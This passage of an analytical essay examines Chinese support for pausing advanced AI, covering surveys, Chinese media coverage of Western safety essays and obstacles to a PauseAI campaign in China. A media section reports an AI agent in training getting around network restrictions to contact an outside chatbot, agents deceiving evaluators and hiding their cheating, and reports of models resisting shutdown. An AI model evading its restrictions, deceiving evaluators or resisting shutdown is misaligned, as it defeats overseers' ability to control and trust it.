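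Yao's signature on the 2025 statement is even stronger evidence, because he endorsed a prohibition that no Chinese official has endorsed. He does not seem to have suffered for it. Seven months later, Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) publicized his latest signature and still listed him as dean of two of the university's institutes. A Turing Award winner whom Xi has praised can probably say things that a junior researcher can't, so his case is little evidence of how freely junior researchers can speak. Liu cut short a remark about communism in his post because he was "worried this won't clear the censors".

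Yao, then, most likely signed for both reasons. There is less reason to think company executives signed out of conviction, since signing earned them a reputation for responsibility and they have kept building more powerful models. Fu Ying spent her career speaking for the Chinese government, so her signature is probably better evidence of what Beijing will tolerate than of her own fears.

In November 2026 the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI could threaten human survival, so repeating that warning is now weaker evidence that a scientist is independent of the state. It would be stronger evidence if a signatory asked for something the leadership did not want, such as holding back a particular Chinese model, or argued in Chinese for a slowdown after the Foreign Ministry's complaint about "fear-mongering". Silence would be harder to interpret, because an adviser with access to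 the State Council might prefer to argue in private.

If state permission were all that mattered, Chinese scientists should stop signing when relations with Washington deteriorate. Twelve of them signed in Venice two months after Beijing suspended arms control talks. This slightly favours conviction as an explanation, although governments often let unofficial meetings continue when official ones stop. Anonymous answers from Chinese AI researchers about a pause would be the best evidence.

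## What surveys show about Chinese support for a pause

Only two surveys seem to have measured Chinese support for a six-month pause, and about a third of respondents were in favor. They date from 2023 and 2024, and neither sampled the general public. Most respondents in the first had used large AI models, and those in the second were students at China's two most prestigious universities. Newer surveys that include China cover other topics, usually trust in AI, its benefits or its regulation.

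### The survey on the open letter

Zeng Yi's research group ran the first survey within days of the Future of Life Institute's open letter. By 4 April 2023, 566 people from most of China's provinces had filled in an anonymous online questionnaire, according to the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence's *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"*. The center did not publish the exact wording of its pause question or explain how it found respondents. The respondents were clearly not typical, since 92% had already heard of "giant AI models" and 85% had used products based on them.

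The center reported four answers:

- 27.4% supported pausing the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months
- 5.7% supported a six-month pause on all large-model research
- 30.6% did not support a pause
- 29.5% did not believe a pause would be effective

It did not report what the other 7% chose. The first two answers add up to 33%, slightly more than the opposition. But the fourth answer makes the result hard to interpret, because someone can think a pause is desirable but won't work. Support for a pause that worked could have been anywhere from 33%, if nobody who gave that answer would have welcomed one, to 63%, if all of them would have.

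Supporters worried that the models were opaque and might escape control, put people out of work or threaten human existence. They also thought development had moved faster than regulation. Opponents and doubters thought the benefits outweighed the risks, that governance should proceed alongside development, or that stopping was impossible. One comment was that "calling for a pause is just a show". Some thought the models were overrated.

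People who worked on large models were the most opposed, at 46%, although more than 24% of AI researchers supported the GPT-4 pause. These subgroups are small. The published percentages are consistent with about 70 large-model workers and as few as 17 psychologists and cognitive scientists, so I wouldn't read much into differences between fields.

The survey found far more support for regulation than for a pause. Of all respondents, 91% wanted a mandatory ethics, safety and governance framework for every large model used in "social services", as did 83% of those who opposed the pause. The 91% figure therefore doesn't measure support for a pause, because it includes most of the pause's opponents.

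### Students at Tsinghua and Peking University

Corvino and Li (2024) surveyed 1,028 students, about half at Tsinghua and half at Peking University, between 18 and 20 April 2024. The Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, published the results in *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* Corvino and Li recruited the students through "Treehole", online forums open only to each university's current students, and paid them between 3 and 20 yuan (up to $2.80) through WeChat. About 60% were men, which Corvino and Li think is close to the actual share at the two universities.

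The first question was whether students would support a worldwide pause of at least six months in "the development of large-scale AI systems". Of the students, 43.3% disagreed or strongly disagreed, 35.2% agreed, and 21% were neutral or uncertain.

Only 17% of the students agreed that AI could eventually threaten the human race, so at least half of those who wanted a pause did not share that fear. They may have had other dangers in mind. Students most often ranked surveillance or loss of privacy as their top concern, at 27%, although existential risk came second. Half of the students expected AI to become more intelligent than humans one day, but many of them did not see it as a threat to humanity.

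The answers on cooperation are more encouraging for advocates of a treaty. Among the students, 61% disagreed that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States, and 26% agreed. But the question did not specify what the two countries would cooperate on, so a student who wanted only a channel for communicating about incidents could also have disagreed.

### The gap with American polls

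Corvino and Li compared their results with two American polls from 2023. YouGov, a polling company, found 58–61% support for a pause, depending on how it framed the question. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked a similar question in April and weighted the answers of 2,444 adults to match the US population. The last column of the table below leaves out everyone who was unsure, neutral or doubtful that a pause would work.

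| Survey | Support | Oppose | Support among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence, China, 2023 | 33% | 31% | 52% |
| Corvino and Li, Chinese students, 2024 | 35% | 43% | 45% |
| YouGov, US, 2023 | 58–61% | 19–23% | 72–76% |
| Rethink Priorities, US, 2023 | 51% | 25% | 67% |

Excluding the undecided and the doubters narrows the gap between Zeng's survey and the American polls but does not close it. Excluding them widens the gap between the students and the Americans by about four to six points. About a fifth of the students were neutral or uncertain, and a similar share of Americans took neither side, so the neutral option does not explain why the students looked less supportive.

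Wording probably explains some of the difference. YouGov told respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the open letter. Rethink Priorities said only that "some" had, and found support 7 to 10 points lower. The two polls also differed in other ways, so the wording may not explain the whole drop. The students' question, as published, did not mention any famous signatories.

The proposals differed too. In April 2023, a halt to training anything more powerful than GPT-4 would mainly have stopped American labs. A year later, the students were asked about "large-scale AI systems" in general, which would have included Chinese ones. But their question specified a worldwide pause, which should have reassured anyone worried about China stopping alone.

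Corvino and Li also asked the students how much they worried about AI's effects on their daily lives, using the same wording as Rethink Priorities. Of the students, 49% worried little or not at all, compared with 72% of Americans. The students were, if anything, more worried than Americans about AI in everyday life, but they were much less worried about extinction. In YouGov's poll, 44% of Americans thought AI was at least somewhat likely to cause human extinction.

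I think the gap in support for a pause was probably real, though the differences in wording may have exaggerated it. Measuring it properly would require asking representative samples in both countries the same question at the same time.

### Nothing newer from China

No Chinese survey since April 2024 appears to have asked about slowing, pausing or banning advanced AI. The Chinese figures therefore reflect opinion before the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, before Chinese labs came within months of the frontier, and before the Foreign Ministry's remarks about "fear-mongering".

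American pollsters have continued to ask the public about AI development. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports that 67% of 1,509 US adults, surveyed in summer 2025, favoured a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks until stronger regulations are in place, while 16% were opposed. The condition probably raised support, since people who mainly want regulation could also say yes. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) found that most Americans did not support developing human-level AI until it is proven safe, though the institute campaigns for that position. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) puts the share who hold that view at 63%, but it measures opinion on the speed of AI development,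 not on stopping it.

Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China’s AI models lead the global race but lack in trust* quotes a pollster who found majority support for a pause "in nearly every country", but the poll probably did not include China. It appears to be the June 2026 survey by the British firm Public First, which polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. GZERO Media (2026) lists the countries, and China is not one of them.

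### Optimism, trust and fear for jobs

Several large surveys include China. The polling company Ipsos questioned 23,216 adults in 30 countries in spring 2025, and the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, analyses the results. The same report covers a survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the Chinese results from that survey.

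The public relations firm Edelman surveyed about 1,000 people in each of five countries in October 2025 for *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025). GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* (2026) reports how young adults in 33 markets rated the dangers of AI in summer 2025. S&P Global Market Intelligence (2026) asked internet users whether AI might replace their jobs.

| Question | China | Comparison |
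|---|---|---|
| AI products have more benefits than drawbacks (Ipsos) | Over 85% | US: under 45% |
| Trust AI (Edelman) | 87% | US: 32% |
| Reject the growing use of AI (Edelman) | 10% | US: 49% |
| AI's dangers are "very serious", Gen Z only (GlobeScan) | 13% | US: 40% |
| AI regulation is required (KPMG) | 63% | Global: 70% |
| AI might replace my job (S&P Global Market Intelligence) | About half | US: about half |

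Chinese people are much more positive about AI than Americans are, but many still worry about it. KPMG found that 67% of Chinese respondents were concerned about negative outcomes and 51% had experienced or seen some, though only 10% thought the risks outweighed the benefits. In Edelman's poll, 54% embraced the growing use of AI, and more than a third neither embraced nor rejected it.

Chinese demand for AI regulation is high but not unusually so. In China, 63% of respondents said regulation is required, below the global 70% reported in KPMG's press release, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025). Among the students surveyed in 2024, 85% agreed that the Chinese government should regulate AI, but that is a different question. Students could agree because they approved of what the government already does, while people asked whether regulation is required may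 have thought they were being asked if they wanted more.

### Why optimists want rules

People can want regulation because they like AI and want it to keep working well. Ding Xuexiang used the same reasoning when he compared AI to a car with good brakes. KPMG found that 69% of Chinese respondents considered current safeguards sufficient, and at least 32% must have thought both that regulation is required and that existing safeguards are enough. When these respondents support regulation, they may just want to keep the present rules.

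Optimism is an equally poor guide to views on a pause. In Zeng's 2023 survey, 86% thought continued research and use of large models would be good for society, yet 33% supported one of the two pauses. At least 19% of respondents, more than half of that pause's supporters, therefore held both views. These views are consistent, because a person can value today's AI and still want time to make the next generation safe. So we cannot infer from Ipsos's 85% how many Chinese people would oppose a pause.

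Fear of losing work is also a poor proxy for support for a pause. S&P Global Market Intelligence found about the same level of job anxiety in China and the United States, although Americans are far more hostile to AI. A Citigroup survey in China found that most people expected AI to replace many jobs, but most also thought it could improve their own earnings. Heavy users were the most likely to hold both views.

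Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* offers a historical explanation. More than 24 million workers in China's state sector had lost their jobs by the end of 1999, as the government exposed state companies to the market. Officials described the change as inevitable, and people learned to treat each new trend as the last bus to prosperity, fearing they would be left behind if they missed it. On this account, someone who tells a pollster that AI is beneficial may partly mean that it's inevitable. The usual questions about trust and benefits can't distinguish that resignation from enthusiasm.

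Asterisk's account is an interpretation that nobody has tested in a survey, but it fits the 30% in 2023 who thought a pause would not be effective. If many Chinese people feel that way, a campaign would gain more by showing that a pause could work than by adding to their fears about AI.

### How far to trust the answers

Most of these surveys ran online. Stanford HAI warns that online samples in emerging economies can overrepresent young, urban and educated people. The Melbourne researchers found that differences between countries remained after they controlled for age and education, but no adjustment can show what people who never go online think.

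It is hard to say which way the student sample is skewed. *Across Generations in the Tech Race* (Shan and Chua, 2025) found that younger Chinese people are more cautious than older ones about the social benefits of science and technology, which would suggest that students overstate national support for a pause. But Edelman found that trust in AI barely differs by age, at 88% of Chinese adults under 35 and 86% of older ones. Students at Tsinghua and Peking University may expect careers in the industry that a pause would restrict.

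Chinese respondents also reported high trust in nearly everyone Edelman asked about. In China, 87% trusted scientists and AI researchers to tell the truth about generative AI, and 83% trusted chief executives to do so, compared with 53% and 27% in the United States. These figures may reflect real trust, but they may also partly reflect a habit of giving generous answers, which would make the 87% who trust AI itself less remarkable.

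Political caution may also have affected the answers. Edelman did not ask its Chinese respondents about their political leanings or their trust in government leaders on AI. Corvino and Li promised anonymity, but students had to supply a WeChat ID to get paid, so a nervous student might have doubted the promise. Corvino and Li considered most of their questions apolitical, except those on regulation and cooperation with the United States. On both topics, the students' answers matched the government's preferences. This could reflect caution or honest agreement, and Americans also strongly supported regulation in some polls.

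Answers to the pause question were probably more reliable in 2024, when respondents had no official position to repeat. China still has no official position on a pause, and official media have given space to the call to prohibit superintelligence, as China Daily did with Zeng's interview. But a respondent who heard the Foreign Ministry's complaint about "fear-mongering" might now guess that supporting a pause is the wrong answer.

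Unfamiliarity may affect the answers more than fear does. Few people anywhere have a settled opinion about halting large training runs, and those without one often agree with whatever statement they are shown. This tendency could have inflated the students' 35%. Their answer on cooperation is more reliable, because the majority had to disagree with the statement to say that cooperation was needed.

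### Getting franker answers

A list experiment is one way to let people answer a sensitive question without revealing their own view. Pollsters randomly divide respondents into two groups. People in the first group see four harmless statements and say how many they agree with, but not which ones. People in the second see the same four plus the sensitive one, such as "China should pause the development of the most powerful AI". If the first group agrees with 2.10 statements on average and the second with 2.45, the difference of 0.35 means that about 35% of people support a pause.

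This privacy makes the estimate less precise. With 1,028 respondents and typical variation in the counts, a list experiment would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, compared with 3 for a direct question. It would need roughly 16,000 respondents to match the direct question's precision. The method also doesn't protect the privacy of anyone who agrees with all five statements, since their total reveals their answer to the sensitive one.

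Randomised response instead has each person privately roll a die, answer "yes" on a one and "no" on a six, and otherwise tell the truth. If 40% say yes, the pollster subtracts the one-sixth who had to say it and divides by the two-thirds who answered freely, which gives 35%. Respondents have to understand and trust the rules, which may be difficult in an online survey that also asks for a WeChat ID.

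A third approach is to vary who proposes the pause. Some respondents would read that Chinese scientists had suggested it, others that an American AI company had, and a control group would see no source. Comparing the groups would show how much of the opposition is to the pause itself rather than to who proposes it, which is important given the reaction to Amodei's essay.

Neither of the Chinese pause surveys used any of these methods, and no published study seems to have applied them to a pause in China. Even a plain question would be useful if it described what most advocates want. Zeng's survey asked about a halt but, as far as its published results show, didn't specify which countries would join. Corvino and Li asked about a worldwide halt but didn't mention enforcement. Nobody seems to have asked Chinese people whether they would accept a pause that inspectors verified in both China and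 the United States.

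## How Chinese media present warnings about advanced AI

Chinese readers can easily find Western warnings about advanced AI and news of calls to pause it. Editors often cut passages that name China or the Communist Party as a threat, but they usually keep the warnings about AI. The coverage shows some of what people in China have had the chance to read, which surveys have not measured. It is much less clear whether the coverage has changed anyone's mind or reached any policymakers.

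### Four Western essays in Chinese

The largest study is *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (AI Frontiers, 2026), by a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. It covers 61 mainland Chinese sources that discussed four Western essays, all of which forecast superintelligence within a few years.

| Essay | Main argument | Chinese sources | Share mentioning US-China competition |
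|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* (Leopold Aschenbrenner) | The US should keep its lead through an AI "Manhattan Project" | 13 | Not published |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* (Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang) | Countries may deter each other from building superintelligence | 6 | Not published |
| *AI 2027* (Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues) | The US and China could race each other to superintelligence | Over 20 | 60% |
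| *The Adolescence of Technology* (Dario Amodei) | Powerful AI brings grave risks, and there are ways to defend against them | Over 20 | 18% |

These essays are warnings, and none is mainly a call for a pause. Aschenbrenner wants something close to the opposite.

Of all the sources, 43% mentioned US-China competition, usually in passing. By subtraction, only about half of the sources on the first two essays can have mentioned it, although the competition is central to both.

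The author classed 85% of the sources as neutral, meaning that they took no position on the essay they discussed. AI Frontiers calls the pattern "serious, sympathetic engagement", but a neutral summary doesn't show sympathy. A technology site may have published one only because it wanted an article quickly. The author also doesn't explain how the search worked or whether a second person checked the coding. The sample is so small that reclassifying three sources would change a percentage by five points.

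Most sources had between 1,000 and 100,000 views, and six had more. The author estimates a total readership of over a million for *AI 2027* and for Amodei's essay, and in the hundreds of thousands for the other two. View counts can include the same person several times. China has more than 600 million generative AI users, according to the *People's Daily*, so a million readers would be fewer than one in 500 users. Who those readers are probably matters more than how many there are. Much of the best coverage came from AI Era and Synced, two accounts on the messaging app WeChat that specialise in AI and have millions of followers each.

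### What editors cut

Wall Street News, a Chinese financial news provider, published a translation of Amodei's essay that omitted only the paragraph singling out the Chinese Communist Party as a threat with a clear path to an "AI-enabled totalitarian nightmare". The translation kept his general discussion of how authoritarian governments might misuse AI. A headhunting firm's translation replaced the Party's name with "large state entities".

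These cuts make the warnings easier to publish in China, but they also remove discussion of the race between the two countries, which the case for a coordinated pause depends on. A reader who learns about the dangers but not the race may reasonably wonder why the Americans don't just stop.

*Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* found similar omissions a year earlier, in nine items published mostly between 4 and 7 April 2025. Sina Finance and the state media outlet The Paper republished an AI Era article whose timeline omitted every event involving China. The most faithful retelling kept the theft of AI models and even the material on Taiwan, but its author had labelled it science fiction and it had 24 views.

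Warnings about AI did not always reach Chinese audiences in full. One user of the video site Bilibili posted only the first 46 minutes of a three-hour interview about *AI 2027*, leaving out the sections on the race with China and on misalignment, where AI pursues goals its makers did not intend. The analysis treats the omission as an editorial choice, though the user may simply have stopped there.

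Both studies describe self-censorship as more likely than state instruction. They are not fully independent, because AI Frontiers cites the earlier analysis on this point, and neither study reports asking an editor. Still, the evidence leans toward self-censorship. The original essays remained accessible in China, and the cuts varied between outlets, whereas a state order would probably have made them more uniform. AI Era published its timeline less than a day after *AI 2027* came out, before The Paper ran it, so the cuts did not begin with the state outlet.

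AI Frontiers also suggests that editors may leave out geopolitics because their readers prefer technology. That might explain why *Superintelligence Strategy* attracted so little coverage, but not why Wall Street News translated almost all of an essay and dropped the paragraph about the Party. An editor who cuts such a paragraph for fear of losing an account is responding to the state, even if no official ordered the cut.

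The two studies differ more on how readers reacted. In April 2025 most items had few views or comments, and several writers dismissed *AI 2027* as alarmist. The exception was a thread on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, which had about 155,000 views. Its commenters openly discussed the passages about China, and many objected to them. Some thought *AI 2027* was "semi-science fiction" written to influence American policy. A few wanted Beijing to take a harder line against the United States, which suggests that an uncut warning about a race can make some readers want to win it.

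### Coverage of calls to stop

Chinese coverage keeps the word "pause" (*zanting*). In May 2023 the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Daily asked Zeng Yi why he had signed the Future of Life Institute's letter. He replied that companies were rushing into large models while few discussed how to prevent the risks (Shen, 2023). He considered a six-month pause necessary but doubted that it would be long enough. In March 2023 the technology site GeekPark ran an article saying that the letter raised a good question but was closer to "performance art". It republished the article on 29 September 2026, four days after OpenAI announced that it had paused training.

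Coverage of the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence used gentler wording. *China Daily*'s English excerpts from an interview with Zeng described the proposal as a "temporary 'prohibition'". *China Daily* added the word "temporary", since the statement that Hardin reproduces has no end date. It ran the excerpts under the headline "Better slow than sorry". *People's Daily* had published the Chinese original a month earlier, and its headline was a question about why the world was paying attention to superintelligence, with no mention of going slower.

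Chinese media covered OpenAI's pause in September 2026 more bluntly. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after an agent in training got around its network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. The state broadcaster's report, *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练* (CCTV News, 2026), had "loss of control" and "pause" in its headline. It also described the Hugging Face incident in July, when OpenAI's agents deceived evaluators and tried to hide their cheating without any human instruction. The websites of China Youth Daily and Beijing News carried the same report.

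Other outlets connected the pause to the wider argument over whether to slow AI development. Beijing Business Today's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reported that OpenAI might pause again as its models improved and that Amodei had called for a slowdown. IT Home's *接连发生AI失控事件，OpenAI再次暂停其最强模型训练* (2026) ended by noting that more and more researchers, and even some chief executives, wanted AI to slow down. On 1 October the *People's Daily* website carried an article from the state newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* under a headline asking whether AI development needed to slow down.

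This story was easy for Chinese editors to run, however, because it was about one American company that had stopped work on its own models for less than two weeks after an embarrassing failure. The CCTV report does not mention Chinese models. Editors would face a harder decision if a well-known Chinese scientist asked DeepSeek to stop a training run.

There is little evidence of how readers reacted to the news. *OpenAI开始断网训练最强模型* (Cheng, 2026) quoted a web user who joked that his broadband provider was better at cutting off the internet than OpenAI's PhDs. Others had asked an OpenAI safety engineer why the company didn't just disconnect its AI. Some of these people may not be Chinese, and they were mocking OpenAI's security without saying whether anyone should stop training. By then OpenAI had resumed training with internet access blocked (Phoenix Technology, *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练，但切断互联网防止意外*,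 2026), so readers could easily have thought it had paused only to fix a security problem.

Amodei's September essay prompted a fuller response from the columnist She Zongming. In DoNews' *AI是《九阴真经》，但Dario Amodei不是王重阳*, the columnist compared frontier AI to a martial arts manual in a famous Chinese novel. Fighters kill each other to possess the manual until a master, Wang Chongyang, wins it and locks it away. She Zongming thought the fears about AI were well founded, but argued that Amodei sells AI and lacks the standing of Wang, who made no money from selling the manual and whose rivals accepted him as a judge.

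### Whether there is an official line

AI Frontiers infers from the free circulation of the essays that China has "no coherent, state-led narrative around transformative AI". Free circulation is fairly weak evidence of this. Chinese censors concentrate on material that could mobilise large numbers of people, as the earlier analysis points out, so they may ignore an essay because it has a small audience. They also don't need to act against an article whose editor has already removed the offensive parts.

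The *People's Daily* came close to setting out an official line in September 2026, in a commentary on Xi's comparison of AI to a fine steed. The commentary argued that regulators should neither neglect AI nor restrain it too much. It added that AI has no consciousness, so whether it does good or harm depends on who uses it and what they want. On this view, the remedy is better rules for users, and a halt would look like too much restraint.

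In June the *People's Daily* had called AI a "key variable" in national security. This counts against the suggestion in *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* that light censorship might mean the race for human-level AI was not yet a national security priority. A government can apparently consider AI important to its security and still let people read foreign forecasts about it.

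But the line still allows outlets to publish strong warnings. The same newspaper published the interview in which Zeng worried about a conscious superintelligence. That September, the news site Guancha, known for its nationalism, retold a warning by OpenAI's chief scientist without softening it. Its *OpenAI首席科学家拉响警报* (2026) said that no lab had solved the problem of monitoring and aligning advanced AI, and that people might be losing control of it.

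Chinese media continued to cover warnings about advanced AI even after official criticism. Two days after the Foreign Ministry complained of "fear-mongering", the portal Sina carried *Anthropic CEO 万字长文* (2026), a summary of Amodei's essay that kept his central demand for slower progress. CCTV ran its headline about OpenAI's pause less than two weeks later. AI Frontiers therefore seems to be right that Chinese media have no fixed position to repeat on a pause. It goes too far in extending this claim to advanced AI in general, because the official view is that development should stay fast.

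### From articles to regulations

AI Frontiers also argues that Chinese technology writers may have "significant influence" over policymakers, but it gives no example of an official who read one of the four essays. To explain how such influence would work, it relies on Sheehan (2024). *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* works backwards from China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes to find where each provision came from.

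Sheehan describes Chinese policymaking as a funnel with four layers: real-world events, the ideology of Xi and the Party, a "world of ideas" in which academics, journalists and companies argue, and the bureaucracies that draft the rules. Foreign ideas also enter the funnel. For example, almost every early article about deepfakes in Chinese state media cited American research. The internet regulator has limited technical expertise and may consult more than a hundred outside experts on a single regulation.

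Sheehan's best example concerns food delivery. Chinese sociologists, drawing partly on American scholarship, had spent years studying how algorithms set delivery workers' routes and deadlines. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* used their research in an exposé about riders who ran red lights, and sometimes died, trying to deliver on time. The article went viral and state media joined in the criticism. Within a year the regulator's draft rules on algorithms included protections for these workers, although police often detained the leaders of their strikes. Advisers on the draft told Sheehan that the article had prompted these protections.

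It would be harder for a warning about superintelligence to influence regulation this way. Public anger about deaths on streets people used every day pushed the regulator to act. A million people reading about a possible catastrophe, most of them in neutral summaries, put no comparable pressure on anyone. The regulator was also already planning to control recommendation algorithms because the Party wanted a say in which news people saw, so the sociologists' concerns could be added to a regulation that was already coming. There is no sign of a Chinese draft regulation on halting AI.

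Companies can use the same route to resist restrictions. In a 2020 report, Tencent's research institute proposed replacing the alarming word "deepfake" with "deep synthesis" and warned governments not to regulate in a hurry. The regulator adopted the new term, although it is unclear whether Tencent lobbied for it directly. It also adopted Tencent's broader definition, so the rules may cover more AI than they otherwise would have. Chinese AI companies would have a much stronger reason to lobby against a pause.

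Mid-level officials also wrote the rules Sheehan studied, and Xi does not appear to have helped. Outside experts can influence a regulation at that level, but Sheehan's cases don't show how a foreign essay would affect a decision that Xi would probably have to make himself.

Western research has a better chance of influencing Chinese testing rules and technical standards. TC260's latest framework already covers reports of models resisting shutdown, and many of those reports presumably came from Western labs. Standards officials could have found them in technical papers rather than on WeChat. Researchers could settle the question with Sheehan's method. They would find when an idea such as self-copying AI first appeared in Chinese state media, follow it into the drafts, and ask the drafters where they got it.

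## Whether a campaign for a pause can organise in China

A campaign like PauseAI could not legally operate in mainland China, and none seems to exist there. Chinese citizens and scientists have stopped or delayed some technologies, but mostly when the state could give way without changing its own plans. A pause on frontier AI would require the state to change its plans.

### How PauseAI campaigns

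Joep Meindertsma put his job on hold to found PauseAI in the Netherlands in May 2023. Its first public action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, according to PauseAI's *About Us*. PauseAI reports that by mid-2026 it had more than 15 national groups and about 200 people applying to volunteer each month, despite having spent less than $600,000 in total.

The volunteers protest, and they write to legislators and meet with them. In February 2026 a few hundred people marched in London from OpenAI's offices to those of Google DeepMind and Meta. The German chapter has briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag. An online tool lets supporters send a personalised email to their representatives in under a minute. A campaign around an AI summit in India produced thousands of emails in 14 countries.

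PauseAI's approach depends on elections. A legislator may find a briefing on AI risk convincing and still do nothing, because her voters have never raised the subject and the AI industry raises it constantly. PauseAI wants her to hear from enough constituents that supporting a pause becomes politically safe. It explains in its FAQ that protests help because they show that people will give up their time for the cause.

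The results so far are modest. Eight members of the European Parliament came to PauseAI's conference there, and PauseAI says the event led one of them, Brando Benifei, to suggest conditional limits on AI development above certain capability levels. In the United States, PauseAI volunteers joined others in lobbying senators to drop a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. The Senate dropped it by 99 votes to 1, so the provision would probably have failed without the volunteers.

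The American political climate has become more favourable since then. In September 2026 the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and the right-wing activist Steve Bannon both called for stronger oversight of AI at the same event, and Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the next day, as Stan (2026) reported in *Hit the brakes*. On 20 October activists in 50 American cities and college campuses walked out to demand a freeze. Irreplaceable, a non-profit that climate activists and civil rights and union leaders had launched that August, organised the walkout, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026).

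AI protests can be small even where protest is legal. Only about two dozen people came to one outside OpenAI's San Francisco office. But a new American group can legally hold a national day of action less than three months after it launches.

### Which steps are open in China

| Step | In a democracy | In mainland China |
|---|---|---|
| Recruit volunteers | Anyone can start a chapter | Foreign groups may not recruit members; domestic groups must register |
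| Protest | Organisers notify the police or get a permit | Police must approve, and almost never do |
| Write to officials | Groups can coordinate thousands of emails | Individuals can complain or comment; coordination is risky |
| Meet legislators | Any constituent can ask | Experts and companies have some access, mostly by invitation |
| Build a bloc of voters | Candidates compete for its support | Voters directly elect only township and county congresses |

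The last row matters most because, even if the police tolerated a Chinese PauseAI, it would have no national election in which to reward or punish politicians. PauseAI US, a separate organisation, expects grassroots pressure on lawmakers to play a "pivotal role" in its work. Deputies to China's National People's Congress owe their seats to lower congresses and ultimately to the Party, so mass emails from the public would give them little reason to act.

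China does have channels for public opinion. Citizens can petition government offices, call city hotlines and comment on draft regulations. Members of the National People's Congress and of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC), an advisory body that includes many scientists and celebrities, submit proposals at their annual meetings. A CPPCC member could propose a pause, which is probably the closest legal equivalent to PauseAI's lobbying, but only people the Party has chosen to consult become members.

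### Foreign groups

China's law on foreign non-governmental organisations took effect on 1 January 2017. A foreign group that wants an office must find an official sponsor, usually a government department in its field, and then register with the police rather than with the civil affairs ministry, which handles Chinese charities. A group without an office can run temporary activities for up to a year, but only through an approved Chinese partner that files the plans with the police.

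Registered groups must send their plans for the coming year to their sponsor and the police. Officers can question staff, inspect offices, copy documents and look into bank accounts. The law bans foreign groups from engaging in or funding "political activities", a term it does not define. In serious cases, people who run unregistered activities can be detained for up to ten days.

Several hundred foreign organisations have registered, many of them trade associations or charities working in health and education. Science and technology is one of the permitted fields, so a foreign institute that wanted to train Chinese engineers in AI testing might find a sponsor. But a ministry is very unlikely to sponsor a campaign to stop AI work that the leadership has told every ministry to promote.

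PauseAI's structure would create an extra problem. PauseAI Global (2026) requires a new local group to get approval from its national chapter or the organising director before it can use PauseAI's resources. Chapters use the name under a licence that the centre can revoke. These rules keep distant volunteers' messaging consistent, but in China they would also make it easy for police to treat a chapter as a branch of a foreign organisation. PauseAI has received money from the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation, and Chinese law forbids unregistered foreign groups from paying Chinese people or organisations to act for them.

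The law is less strict about academic exchange. Foreign universities and scientific institutes that work with Chinese counterparts come under separate rules. This helps explain why scientists can meet in Beijing to sign a statement on red lines, although a foreign group could not hand out leaflets there with the same text.

### Domestic groups

A purely Chinese campaign would not fall under the law on foreign organisations, but it would still need permission. Under regulations dating from 1998, a membership association normally needs an official sponsor and then approval from the civil affairs authorities. It must have at least 50 individual members or 30 member organisations, and officials can refuse if a similar group already exists in the area. Since 2013 the government has let some scientific and charitable groups register without a sponsor, but officials decide which groups qualify.

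Many Chinese groups get round this by registering as companies or by staying small and informal. That can work for years if officials find a group useful or harmless, but the group has little protection when those officials change their minds.

Universities supervise student societies closely, which would probably make it hard for a campaign to recruit students, even though about a third of those surveyed at Tsinghua and Peking University supported a pause. In 2018 Marxist students from several elite universities travelled to Shenzhen to support factory workers who were trying to form a union. Police detained dozens of people, even though the students cited the Party's own ideology. The students had organised across cities and taken sides in a real dispute, and a national pause campaign would have to do both.

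### Protest and online organising

China's constitution guarantees freedom of assembly and demonstration. The 1989 law that governs it requires organisers to apply to the police at least five days ahead and to name the people responsible. It also bars people from organising or joining a protest in a city where they don't live, which rules out bringing supporters to Beijing. During the 2008 Olympics the authorities set aside three parks in Beijing for protests but approved none of the 77 applications they received.

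People protest anyway, usually about unpaid wages, land or housing. Officials often tolerate small local protests and may give in to them, but police may detain anyone they consider an organiser. Prosecutors can charge organisers with "picking quarrels and provoking trouble", a vague offence that carries up to five years in prison.

Organising online is not much easier. Users must link their accounts to their real identities, and under rules from 2017 whoever starts a chat group is responsible for managing what its members post. The media coverage of *AI 2027* suggests that people can usually share a frightening essay about superintelligence, but a post asking readers to gather outside DeepSeek's offices would be far more likely to be removed.

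### Who is there now

PauseAI's list of chapter leaders from early 2026 covers Europe, North America, Africa and Australia, with nobody in China or elsewhere in Asia. By mid-2026, PauseAI was building contacts in Asia. It said that with a budget of about $1 million a year it would focus on new chapters there, but it did not specifically mention mainland China.

PauseAI doesn't seem to produce campaign material in Chinese, and it would have trouble reaching mainland readers if it did. Its volunteers coordinate mainly on Discord, and its other channels include YouTube, Facebook, WhatsApp and Telegram. China blocks all five. Some people in China may follow PauseAI through a VPN, but there is no sign that they have formed a group.

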